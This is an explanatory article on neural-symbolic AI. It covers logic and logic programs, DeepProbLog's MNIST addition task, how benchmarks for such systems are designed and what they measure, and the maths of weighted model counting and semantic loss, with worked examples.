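# Neural-Symbolic AI: Combining Logical Reasoning with Deep Learning, and What Its Benchmarks Should Measure

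## What neural-symbolic AI combines and what it is meant to achieve

Neural-symbolic AI, also called neurosymbolic AI or NeSy, combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules that a computer can reason over. Researchers combine them so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), symbolic systems reason soundly but break down when information is incomplete, and their computations become intractable in complex settings. Neural networks can handle partial and noisy data, but often lack explicit reasoning that a person could inspect. A combined system is meant to learn from data and also follow explicit rules. Whether it does has to be tested, and much of the field's evidence so far comes from small artificial tasks.

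### Networks, formulas and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, an engineer supplies inputs together with the desired outputs. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. After many such steps, the network gives mostly correct outputs for new inputs of the same kind. For sorting inputs into classes, such as naming the digit in a picture, the output is usually a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1.

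A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, where a person cannot readily recognise it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the rule square(x) → rectangle(x), which means that if x is a square, then x is a rectangle. A person understands the rule at once, and a program can apply it to any x.

Propositional logic, the simplest logic, builds formulas by joining statements that are either true or false with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives the example happy ⇒ (coffee ∨ publication), meaning that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. The three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, called truth assignments. All of them satisfy the formula except the one with happiness but neither coffee nor publication. A set of formulas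 entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true under every assignment that makes all the formulas true. For example, the formula above, together with the facts "happy" and "no coffee", entails "publication".

Logic programs extend this to objects and the relations between them. A rule has a head and a body, and the head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. A fact is a rule with no conditions. Bader and Hitzler's *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* gives rules under which anyone who receives or buys a thing owns it, and anyone who owns a thing can sell it. Add the fact that John gives Josephine a book, and it follows that Josephine owns the book and can therefore sell it. The program needs no past example of Josephine selling anything, and the same rules apply to any other person or object. But someone has to supply the starting fact in symbols, because a camera produces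 only pixels.

### From input to answer

The usual arrangement closes that gap by placing a network in front of the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe it as a chain:

input x → concept extractor → concepts c → inference layer, using background knowledge K → answer y

The input x is raw data, such as an image from a car's dashboard camera. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps x to c, a set of probabilities or truth values for a fixed list of concepts, such as "pedestrian present" or "red light present". The background knowledge K is a formula that relates the concepts to the answer y. For example, K may require the car to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers write K using concepts because nobody could write a rule about pedestrians using pixel values. The inference layer derives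 y from c and K.

Suppose the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and the system treats the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the inference layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. Other designs let the rule be partly true, or apply it only during training. Marconato and colleagues note that the main designs agree with ordinary logic, and so with each other, whenever the extractor gives every concept a probability of 0 or 1. Their outputs can differ when the probabilities fall in between, which matters most while the network is still learning.

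Training data for such systems normally contain x and y but not c, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. In this setup, called distant supervision, the network receives only the final answer as a label and must learn the concepts from it.

The field's standard illustration is MNIST addition, which *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used to test a logic programming language with neural networks built in. MNIST is a collection of images of single handwritten digits. The system receives two of these images, say a 3 and a 5, and the training label gives only their sum, 8, not the individual digits. Here x is the pair of images, c is a pair of digits (C₁, C₂), each from 0 to 9, and y is one of the 19 possible sums from 0 to 18. The background knowledge is K = (Y = C₁ + C₂), a single line of code in DeepProbLog, so the system only has to learn to recognize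 digits.

Some labels narrow down the digits more than others. A sum of 0 fixes both digits, but a sum of 8 leaves nine possible ordered pairs and a sum of 9 leaves ten. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that fit the label. The digit reader improves over many examples, though with unlucky data a system can learn wrong digits that still give the right sums.

The task is convenient because K is complete, correct and readily available. For the same reason, it poorly represents most practical problems, where rules are incomplete and take work to collect.

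### Four hopes

In November 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to plan how the field could move from artificial tasks to practical use. One working group named four promises of neural-symbolic systems: data efficiency, better generalisation when the data change, controllability and modularity. Its brief account appears in the seminar report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen). *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the reasoning and presents the claims about data efficiency and generalisation as research hypotheses. The claims about controllability and modularity should be treated as hypotheses too.

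Neural-symbolic AI is meant partly to reduce the training data a network needs. Explicit rules could do this by excluding many of the functions the network might otherwise fit. In MNIST addition, a plain network that maps two images directly to a sum has to handle 100 combinations of digits, while a digit classifier has to distinguish only ten classes. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives this as the reason DeepProbLog learned faster than a plain network and reached higher accuracy. DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, while the plain network had to learn it. The comparison shows that a correct and complete rule saves data, but not how much a partial rule would save.

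The saving matters most where labels are expensive. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report of an earlier Dagstuhl seminar in July 2025, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues put the price of annotating a medical image at up to 50 dollars. They also warn that supplying knowledge takes work, because someone must acquire it, represent it and make sure it is relevant. A fair test would therefore count the work of writing the rules as well as the number of labelled examples.

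**Generalisation under shift.** The rules of addition also hold for numbers that did not appear in training. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that their approach extends to numbers of several digits without further training, because the same network reads the digit in each position. More generally, Marra and colleagues suggest that explicit rules and reusable parts could help a system handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. They add that any benefit depends on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting. The benefit also depends on perception, since a rule for longer sums does not help if the handwriting changes and the network misreads the digits.

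**Controllability.** Penalizing rule violations during training makes them less likely, but the network can still trade compliance against other objectives. A separate decision layer can check each proposed output and repair or reject it before it takes effect. Hitzler and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Writing a safety constraint into the loss makes the car more likely to comply, but only a final reasoning layer can guarantee compliance. That guarantee depends on the network detecting what is on the road. If it misses a pedestrian, the reasoning layer will apply K correctly and still let the car proceed.

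An explicit interface between perception and reasoning makes a system modular, so engineers can inspect, replace or reuse one part without retraining the other. For example, a digit reader trained on sums could be reused in any other task that involves digits. Marconato and colleagues list reuse among the main benefits, along with interpretability, since a user can trace an answer back to the concepts behind it. They stress that both benefits require the learned concepts to mean what their names suggest.

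Researchers have pursued some of these aims more than others. Saker and colleagues examined 43 neural-symbolic papers from leading conferences and credited 25 with interpretability, eight with handling data unlike the training data, and seven with learning from small data sets. Interpretability, the most common benefit, is also among the hardest to measure. Hitzler and colleagues describe the available measures of explainability as far from standardised.

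### From threshold units to the present revival

Researchers were relating logic to networks before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simple units, each of which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. A unit with a negative weight can compute "not". Bader and Hitzler treat the resulting theorem as the field's starting point. It states that for every finite state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols, there is a network of threshold units that behaves identically, and vice versa.

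The two traditions nevertheless developed separately after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI. Symbolic researchers wrote knowledge as explicit rules, while connectionists trained neural networks. Symbolic methods dominated until backpropagation made it practical to train networks in the 1980s. Artur d'Avila Garcez, who has worked on joining the two traditions for more than twenty years, told the July 2025 seminar that their separation had delayed progress.

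In the 1990s researchers began to build rules into networks directly. Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed in 1994 how to translate a propositional logic program into a network with one hidden unit per rule. Each unit becomes active when all its rule's conditions hold, and it then activates the rule's conclusion. Feeding the outputs back in as inputs lets the network work through chains of rules, and for suitable programs the outputs eventually stop changing. KBANN, a system from the same period, compiled approximately correct rules into a network and corrected them by training on data. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) explains that CILP, a related system, used recurrent networks with continuous units instead of all-or-nothing ones, which made the encoded program trainable by backpropagation. According to *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), these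 logic-based systems could not learn their own representations or reason over large, noisy data, and interest in them fell in the 2010s as deep learning succeeded without them.

The revival is easy to date. In their search of five leading conferences from 2011 to 2020, Saker and colleagues found one neural-symbolic paper before 2016, two in 2016 and 40 from 2017 onwards. The numbers were still tiny, given that one of the five conferences accepted 1,900 papers in 2020 alone. Saker and colleagues sorted their papers by a scheme that the computer scientist Henry Kautz had proposed in a 2020 lecture (two papers fit two types):

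| How Kautz's types connect network and symbols | Papers |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and come out, but all processing is neural | 13 |
| A symbolic problem solver calls a network to recognise patterns, as in the Go program AlphaGo | 9 |
| Training compiles symbolic rules into a network | 10 |
| A network passes its output on to a symbolic reasoner | 13 |
| A neural engine contains a symbolic reasoner | 0 |

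The chain from x to y described above is of the type in which a network passes its output to a reasoner. Kautz proposed the empty category as a goal for future research. The published version of the lecture, from 2022, has six types.

The revival of neural-symbolic AI has coincided with the greatest successes of purely neural systems. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, observe that neural results since 2017 have raised doubts about whether neural-symbolic methods are competitive at all, especially in language and vision. Outperforming a small plain network, as DeepProbLog did in 2018, does little to resolve those doubts.

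### A disputed definition

Researchers still disagree about which systems belong to the field. De Smet and De Raedt complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems with no generally accepted formal definition behind them, and they blame a habit of building bespoke systems to top the latest benchmarks. Their own proposal defines neural-symbolic inference as a calculation with two ingredients. A logic function l gives each truth assignment ω a value, in the simplest case 1 if ω satisfies the formula φ and 0 if it does not. A belief function b, usually computed by a network, gives ω a weight. When the number of assignments is finite, inference means computing

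F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), summed over all assignments ω.

When there are infinitely many assignments, an integral replaces the sum. De Smet and De Raedt show that the formula covers many well-known systems, including some that look quite different.

Definitions of neural-symbolic AI differ on whether the learner must be neural. The strict reading, which De Smet and De Raedt describe as dominant in the field's own journal and conference, requires network-based learning and logical reasoning. Their formula, however, does not require b to come from a network. Without a network, and with probabilities as beliefs, the definition describes an older field, statistical relational AI. Hitzler and colleagues raise the same question about inductive logic programming, which has traditionally learned rules from examples without a network.

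Researchers also have not settled whether the reasoning must be strict logic. Some systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Others replace logical operations with learned neural ones. De Smet and De Raedt count this second kind as neural-symbolic, but concede that doing so reopens the debate about what makes a system symbolic. A working group at the November 2025 seminar wanted to go further and accept state machines, grammars and data schemas as symbolic knowledge, because practical systems already rely on them.

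Systems also differ in how tightly the neural and symbolic parts are coupled. In DeepProbLog, the error in the final answer passes back through the logic to adjust the network, so the two parts are trained together. At the loosest, a program might look up facts in a database and paste them into a language model's prompt, and Hitzler and colleagues leave open whether that qualifies as neural-symbolic AI. The broad definitions used at the November seminar and on the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's recent papers, also include language models with tools and verifiers.

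The choice of definition changes what counts as evidence for the field. Under the broad definition, participants in the November seminar could claim AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as examples of neural-symbolic principles. Neither program clearly qualifies under the strict definition, so the case for the field then depends much more on tasks like MNIST addition.

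## Choosing the task: symbols, rules and what is supervised

MNIST addition uses the ten digits as concepts, supplies the rule for addition and labels only the sums. Other choices would have tested a different ability, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the task was set up.

### What counts as a logical task

Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, proposed a definition broad enough to cover arithmetic, puzzles and much else. A logical task has symbols for its inputs and outputs, a finite number of rules relating those symbols, and an algorithm that uses the rules to determine exactly one output for each input. Each part makes its own demand on a system that learns from examples:

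| Part | In the task | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A finite set of discrete signs, whose combinations carry meaning | Handle the given symbols and invent internal ones |
| Rules | Finite in number, ideally without exceptions | Find the rules and turn them into reusable operations |
| Algorithm | A procedure that derives every answer from the rules | Find a procedure and follow it strictly over many steps |

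Addition in base ten needs twelve symbols: the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign. The rules are the single-digit sums and how to carry, and the algorithm is the column method that children learn at school. There are infinitely many addition problems but only a few rules, so a system that has found the rules should be able to add numbers of any length. A designer can also adjust the difficulty by changing the base, since the table of single-digit sums has four entries in base two and 100 in base ten.

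Fujisawa and Kanai treat perception separately from logical reasoning. Replacing printed digits with handwritten ones, as in MNIST addition or visual Sudoku, adds image recognition to a logical task. Keeping the two apart helps diagnose errors, because a wrong sum can come from a misread digit or from faulty addition.

Taken literally, the definition covers too much, including problems that require an enormous search and even writing text, whose rules nobody could list completely. Fujisawa and Kanai therefore limit themselves to tasks with a "white-box algorithm", meaning one short enough for people to write down in words or code and carry out in practice. They do so because nobody knows how much extrapolation is possible for an arbitrary task, and because it is hard to build an interpretable system for a task that has no short, readable solution. They admit that the boundary is relative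 and qualitative. The restriction also means that a programmer who knows the rules could solve any of these tasks with ordinary code, so a good score matters because it can show that the system learned the rules.

Recent work implements the definition in software. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), a task family consists of a generator and a validator. The generator produces a problem in words and a hidden, structured description of it. A rule-based solver computes the one correct answer from that description, and the validator accepts an answer only if it matches. Such programs also need checking. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited Reasoning Gym, an existing collection of 105 generated tasks, and confirmed serious defects in 13 of them. One scorer gave full marks to any non-blank answer.

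### Symbols with arbitrary meanings

The symbols of a logical task need not have their usual meanings. Suppose each digit stands for the next number up, so "0" means one, "3" means four and "5" means six, while "9" means zero. Four plus six is ten, so the correct equation is "3 + 5 = 09". The rules of addition are the same, but a model trained on thousands of examples of "3 + 5 = 8" will get the answer wrong if it relies on memory. Fujisawa and Kanai suggest shuffling the digits in this way and observe that it hinders pre-training, the initial training of a model on a large general collection of data.

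Shuffling does not remove everything a model brings from pre-training. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find shortest paths through mazes, representing each location with a token, or unit of text, that the model had never encountered. They repeated the experiment with copies of the model saved at different stages of its pre-training on ordinary text and code. Copies with more pre-training did better on mazes larger than those in their maze training. New symbols prevent a model from recalling facts about the old ones, but it can apparently still use more general procedures. To test learning from scratch, a designer has to start with an untrained network.

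### One task or a family of tasks

Many functions fit any finite set of examples, so every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions about which function to prefer. Convolutional networks have a bias that suits images. Fujisawa and Kanai want to find a comparable bias for logical tasks, and they argue that studying a single task is a poor way to find it. A developer who tailors a network to addition builds part of the solution into the design, which leaves the network less to learn. Hand-made features for recognising MNIST digits are of little use for other images, and Fujisawa and Kanai expect a system built only for arithmetic to be similarly limited. Besides arithmetic, their proposed family of tasks therefore includes Sudoku, navigation on a grid, translating commands into actions, and ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

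By this standard, DeepProbLog openly uses a hand-written solution to the addition half of MNIST addition, so the score measures only how well the network reads digits.

The argument for a family assumes that tasks which fit the definition call for similar biases. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, produced evidence against this. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Four of the tasks appear below. The scores are percentages of correct output symbols for the best run of each design:

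| Task | RNN | LSTM | Tape-RNN | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even count) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 20 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 100 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 50 |

All four tasks have white-box algorithms, yet no single design reached 90% on all of the first three. Differences in memory explain much of this pattern. An RNN (recurrent neural network) reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state, which is enough for parity because the network only has to remember "odd" or "even". Sorting a few kinds of symbol requires a count of each kind, and an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, can count. Addition requires storing a whole number until the other one arrives, and a Tape-RNN has a writable memory for that. A transformer,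 the design behind today's language models, has no running state and compares all the symbols with one another at once.

These were small networks from 2022, but later theory supports the division. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting and copying a sequence without repeats among the tasks that transformers can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. Addition, parity and copying with repeats are much harder. The leading hypothesis is that a transformer can extend a task to longer inputs if and only if the task can be solved by a program in C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs work largely by counting symbols and comparing the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that general copying falls outside the class of programs it studies. Addition must too, because adding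 zero to a number copies it.

Even tasks inside the class can differ greatly in how much training data they need. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, consider parity for strings with at most *k* copies of the letter *a*. A C-RASP program exists for every *k*, but in experiments transformers already fail at *k* = 50. They prove that the number of training strings that guarantees success grows exponentially with *k*, which helps explain the failure. For the similar-looking task of checking whether a string has more than *k* copies of *a*, that number grows only polynomially.

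Some evidence also favours a shared bias. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained one graph neural network, which passes messages along the links between items, to carry out algorithms for sorting, searching, path-finding and geometry. So one design can serve many logical tasks, at least when the designer can express them all as graphs.

The experiments of Cai and colleagues come closest to a direct test. A transformer trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they trained it at the same time to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, it could often add numbers of about that length, although the results varied from run to run. The benefit disappeared when, as a control, they replaced subtraction with copying the first of the two numbers, in the same format and at the greater length. Copying a number fits the definition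 of a logical task just as well as subtraction, but its procedure has little in common with addition.

Studies of language models show similarly selective transfer. In *ArgGYM* (2026), training on problems about rules with exceptions more than doubled a model's success on complete tasks of that kind. The model's overall scores on two other logic benchmarks did not change, but on one of them it scored 6.3 points lower on questions about which rule takes priority. Sileo and colleagues found that reducing Reasoning Gym to 50 selected tasks improved one downstream test but worsened most others. This supports training on a broad mixture, although some tasks contributed little, and Sudoku-like grids remained weak even after accounting for their length.

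A family of tasks therefore guards well against solutions tailored to one problem, but tasks that meet the definition may need different biases. Designers would do better to group tasks by the procedure and memory they require, and to report each result separately. An average over the table above would hide that the Tape-RNN adds perfectly and the transformer barely beats guessing.

### Four kinds of benchmark

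The benchmarks in actual use differ mainly in what the designer supplies and what the system must predict. Manhaeve, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 73 popular ones into four kinds, using a scheme from 2023:

| Kind | What the system does | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant supervision | Learns concepts from labels on the final answer | MNIST addition | 50 |
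| Knowledge base completion | Fills in missing facts in a store of facts | FB15k-237 | 16 |
| Structured prediction | Labels many linked items together | CiteSeer | 5 |
| Learning to optimise | Approximates the best solution to a problem too costly to solve exactly | Choosing hardware for an algorithm | 2 |

FB15k-237 contains facts about people, organisations and places. Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi explain in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* that such collections store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, given that Lyon is in France and France is in Europe, a system might have to supply the missing triple (Lyon, located in, Europe). CiteSeer consists of scientific papers, each described by the words it contains. The system is given the topics of some papers and has to infer the rest, using the rule that a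 paper probably shares a topic with the papers it cites. In learning to optimise, the logic makes the proposed solution more likely to satisfy the constraints.

Distant supervision accounts for more than two-thirds of the list, so most of these benchmarks test whether a network can learn concepts when given the rules. They reveal little about whether it can find the rules itself, or use rules that are only usually true, as in CiteSeer. The figure of 50 also overstates the variety, since seven of the benchmarks have MNIST in their names. Counting benchmarks does not show how often researchers use each one, but results for individual systems are also spread unevenly across tasks. Of the 26 systems that Manhaeve and colleagues compare, 17 had results on distant supervision, 13 on knowledge base completion and eight on structured prediction. Only one system had results on all three, and none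 had results on learning to optimise.

Part of the reason, Manhaeve and colleagues suggest, is that exact probabilistic reasoning takes too much computation on the large networks of facts in the other kinds of benchmark. Another reason is convenience. Ott, Ledaguenel and colleagues (2023) observe in *How to Think About Benchmarking Neurosymbolic AI?* that researchers often build a dataset to fit the system they want to test. They also find that datasets with difficult images tend to have simple rules, and vice versa. They name one early exception, a collection of traffic videos whose labels obey a rich set of logical constraints.

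### One traffic rule, several tasks

Much depends on how the designer sets up the task. Ott and colleagues recommend starting from a formal definition, in which every correct set of labels satisfies a stated formula. For the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and only then, the formula is S ⇔ (R ∨ P), where R means "red light present", P means "pedestrian present" and S means "stop". Four of the eight possible combinations of R, P and S satisfy it.

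The choice of symbols limits what any rule can express. With only R and P, no rule can make the car give way to an ambulance. R also needs a precise meaning. If R is true whenever the picture contains a red light, a light for another lane will produce "stop" when a careful driver would carry on.

Next, the designer decides how much of the rule to supply. R and P have four combinations, and each could lead to "stop" or "go", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. If the designer supplies the whole rule, the model only has to learn perception. Supplying just "if the light is red, stop" settles two of the four combinations and leaves four possible rules.

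What to label is a separate choice. If annotators mark R and P in every image, the concept extractor is an ordinary classifier and can train without the rule. If they mark only S, "go" still means that R and P are both false, but "stop" leaves three possibilities. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how the logic must then consider every combination of concepts that fits the label, although only one may be correct. With ten hazards instead of two, "stop" would leave 1,023 combinations.

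| Rule | Training labels | What the system has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | S only | To recognise red lights and pedestrians |
| Supplied | R, P and S | The same, with direct help |
| Not supplied | R, P and S | To recognise both, and the rule |
| Not supplied | S only | The same, without being told what the concepts are |

A high score on S does not guarantee that the system has learned what the table lists. R and P are interchangeable in the formula, so an extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians would still give the right answer every time. A few images labelled for R and P would expose the mistake.

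Network size is also part of the set-up. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) uses the arrangement in the top row of the table, with generated formulas in place of the traffic rule. It compares a version of DeepProbLog with a plain network of the same architecture that predicts the answer directly. DeepProbLog did better when the networks were small, but deeper plain networks performed about as well. A benchmark that uses only one small network could therefore make the supplied rule look more useful than it is.

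### How much logic a task should contain

One working group at the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar advised designers to avoid logic-heavy tasks, arguing that "a little logic goes a long way" because many practical problems need only a few simple constraints. The group recommended testing how well a system uses a small amount of meaningful knowledge, for example by adding a few rules to an existing dataset (Thanapalasingam et al.).

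The group counts grammars, schemas and planning languages as symbolic knowledge, so it wanted benchmarks to accept them alongside logic, in a standard input format. A schema could require a driving system's output to contain one field, "action", whose value is either "stop" or "go". A grammar could define which sequences of commands are valid. In a planning language such as PDDL, an engineer states what must be true before an action and what changes after it, so "cross the junction" might require a green light. Reusing such existing specifications would make realistic tasks easier to build.

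The advice suits tests of practical usefulness, but a benchmark with only a few simple constraints cannot show whether a system can handle long or intricate reasoning. More demanding logic also seems to make better training material. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a language model trained on synthetic problems at five levels of logical expressiveness. After about 100 training steps, its average gain on other benchmarks rose steadily with the level, from 2.32 to 6.33 percentage points.

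Designers who choose tasks because a little knowledge helps also build the desired result into the test. Another working group at the same seminar warned against benchmarks that favour neural-symbolic methods without reflecting the real difficulties of the field they are meant to represent. Designers can reduce that risk by taking tasks from an application before they know whether rules will help, and by keeping those where rules make no difference.

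## Joining a network to logic through probabilities

When a benchmark supplies the rule and labels only the answer, training has to use errors in the answer to correct the network's weights. Ordinary logic does not help, because a formula is either true or false, and a slight change in a weight usually does not change its truth value. One solution is to compute the probability of the right answer from the network's probabilities for the concepts. This probability changes smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can use it.

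### How DeepProbLog computes an answer

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, an older language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* illustrates ProbLog with a burglar alarm. An earthquake has probability 0.2 and a burglary 0.1, and either one sets off the alarm. If the alarm rings, Mary hears it with probability 0.5, and she calls if she hears it. Each way of making the facts true or false is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those truth values. Adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the rules imply that Mary calls gives 0.14.

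In DeepProbLog, some of the probabilities come from a neural network. The connection is a neural predicate, a statement whose probability is one of the network's outputs. A program for MNIST addition needs only two lines:

```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: shows(Image, D).
total(Left, Right, Sum) :- shows(Left, D1), shows(Right, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
```

In the first line, `reader` is the network, which takes an image and assigns a probability to each of the ten statements from `shows(Image, 0)` to `shows(Image, 9)`. According to the second line, two images have a given total if the left one shows D1, the right one shows D2, and D1 + D2 equals that total.

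Suppose the label for images A and B is 5. The query, meaning the statement whose probability the system has to compute, is then `total(A, B, 5)`. DeepProbLog takes five steps:

1. It reasons backwards from the query and collects every possible proof. Six pairs of digits add up to 5, from (0, 5) to (5, 0), so the digits 6 to 9 drop out.
2. The network processes both images and supplies the probabilities of the remaining digits.
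3. DeepProbLog combines the proofs into one propositional formula, which is true exactly when the query is true.
4. A compiler rewrites the formula as a circuit, a step known as knowledge compilation.
5. The probabilities enter at the bottom of the circuit. Each "and" multiplies its inputs, each "or" adds them, and the probability of the query comes out at the top.

Say the network considers only 2 and 3 possible. It gives image A a probability of 0.2 for a 2 and 0.8 for a 3, and image B a probability of 0.7 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 3. Two of the six proofs then have a probability above zero, and the result is

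P(sum = 5) = P(A = 2) × P(B = 3) + P(A = 3) × P(B = 2) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

Here the formula needed no rewriting because the two proofs cannot both hold, but in general a formula does need it. The traffic rule stops the car for a red light (R) or a pedestrian (P). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, replacing "or" with addition gives an impossible 1.1, because the sum counts twice the case where both are present. A compiler avoids this by rewriting R ∨ P as R ∨ (¬R ∧ P), which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The branches of the new "or" exclude each other, a property called determinism. The circuit also needs decomposability, meaning that the inputs to an "and" share no statements. Otherwise "P and P" would get a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of 0.2.

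### The weighted model count and the semantic loss

The number at the top of the circuit is a weighted model count. A model, in this sense, is a truth assignment that satisfies the formula. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, define the count for a formula φ and weights w as

WMC(φ; w) = Σ ∏ w(l), where the sum runs over all models I of φ and the product over all literals l in I.

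A literal is a statement or its negation, and its weight is the probability that it is true. Weighting literals this way gives the simplest form of De Smet and De Raedt's sum F(φ), in which the belief function multiplies these probabilities.

To make the labelled answer more probable, DeepProbLog's training minimises the negative logarithm of its probability. In the example, this loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.478, and it would be zero if the network gave all its probability to pairs that add up to 5.

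Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, apply the same quantity to any logical constraint on a network's outputs. For a constraint α and output probabilities p, the semantic loss is

Lˢ(α, p) ∝ −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pⱼ),

where the sum runs over the assignments that satisfy α, i over the statements that are true in an assignment and j over those that are false. The addition example fits this form too. If only 2s and 3s are possible, a sum of 5 means that exactly one image shows a 3. The two probabilities of a 3 are 0.8 and 0.3, so the constraint holds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and the loss is again 0.478.

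Xu and colleagues derive this loss from a list of axioms and prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies them all. Logically equivalent formulas therefore always have the same loss, however an engineer writes the rule. The fuzzy methods they compared this loss with lack this property.

The two methods differ mainly in when they use the logic. DeepProbLog uses its program both in training and for every prediction. With the semantic loss, an engineer adds a term to the ordinary training loss, and the trained network then makes predictions without the logic. The semantic loss is also less expressive. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that it handles only propositional formulas, while DeepProbLog has rules about objects and relations.

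Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. For each edge, the network predicted whether it belonged to the path. Without the semantic loss, it got 86% of the edges right, but only 7% of its outputs were valid paths. Adding the loss raised the share of valid paths to 70% and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on single edges fell to 83%. Accuracy on single edges alone would not have shown this improvement. Still, 30% of the outputs were not valid paths, because nothing checks them after training.

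The semantic loss can also use unlabelled images, since each must belong to exactly one class. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that gain may not come from the logic, because a standard penalty on indecisive outputs reached 96.3%.

### What the network learns from a sum

Improving the digit reader requires calculating how each digit's probability affects the loss. In the example, P(sum = 5) changes with a digit's probability at a rate equal to the probability of its partner. If P(A = 3) rises by 0.01, for instance, P(sum = 5) rises by 0.007, because B is a 2 with probability 0.7. Dividing this rate by 0.62 and changing the sign gives the gradient of the loss.

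| Digit | Network's probability | Gradient of P(sum = 5) | Gradient of the loss | Probability given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
| A = 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.13 | 0.90 |
| B = 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.29 | 0.90 |
| B = 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.10 |

The last column is the posterior, the probability of a digit once the label is known. The pair (3, 2) contributes 0.56 of the total 0.62, so its posterior is 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90. The pair (2, 3) has the remaining 0.10.

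All four loss gradients are negative, so raising any of these probabilities would lower the loss. But the probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so 2 and 3 trade off against each other, and the update raises the one with the steeper gradient. The network's final layer, a softmax, enforces the sum by converting a raw score for each digit into a probability. The gradient with respect to a raw score is the network's probability minus the posterior. For A = 3 it is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, and for B = 2 it is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. The update therefore moves A towards 3 and B towards 2, with a stronger push for B, where the network was less certain.

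The effect is the same as training on ordinary labels that give image A a 0.90 probability of being a 3 and a 0.10 probability of being a 2, and the reverse for image B. Marra and colleagues describe a method, EM-NeSy, that first computes these posteriors and then trains the network on them as labels. With exact inference, it gives the same gradient.

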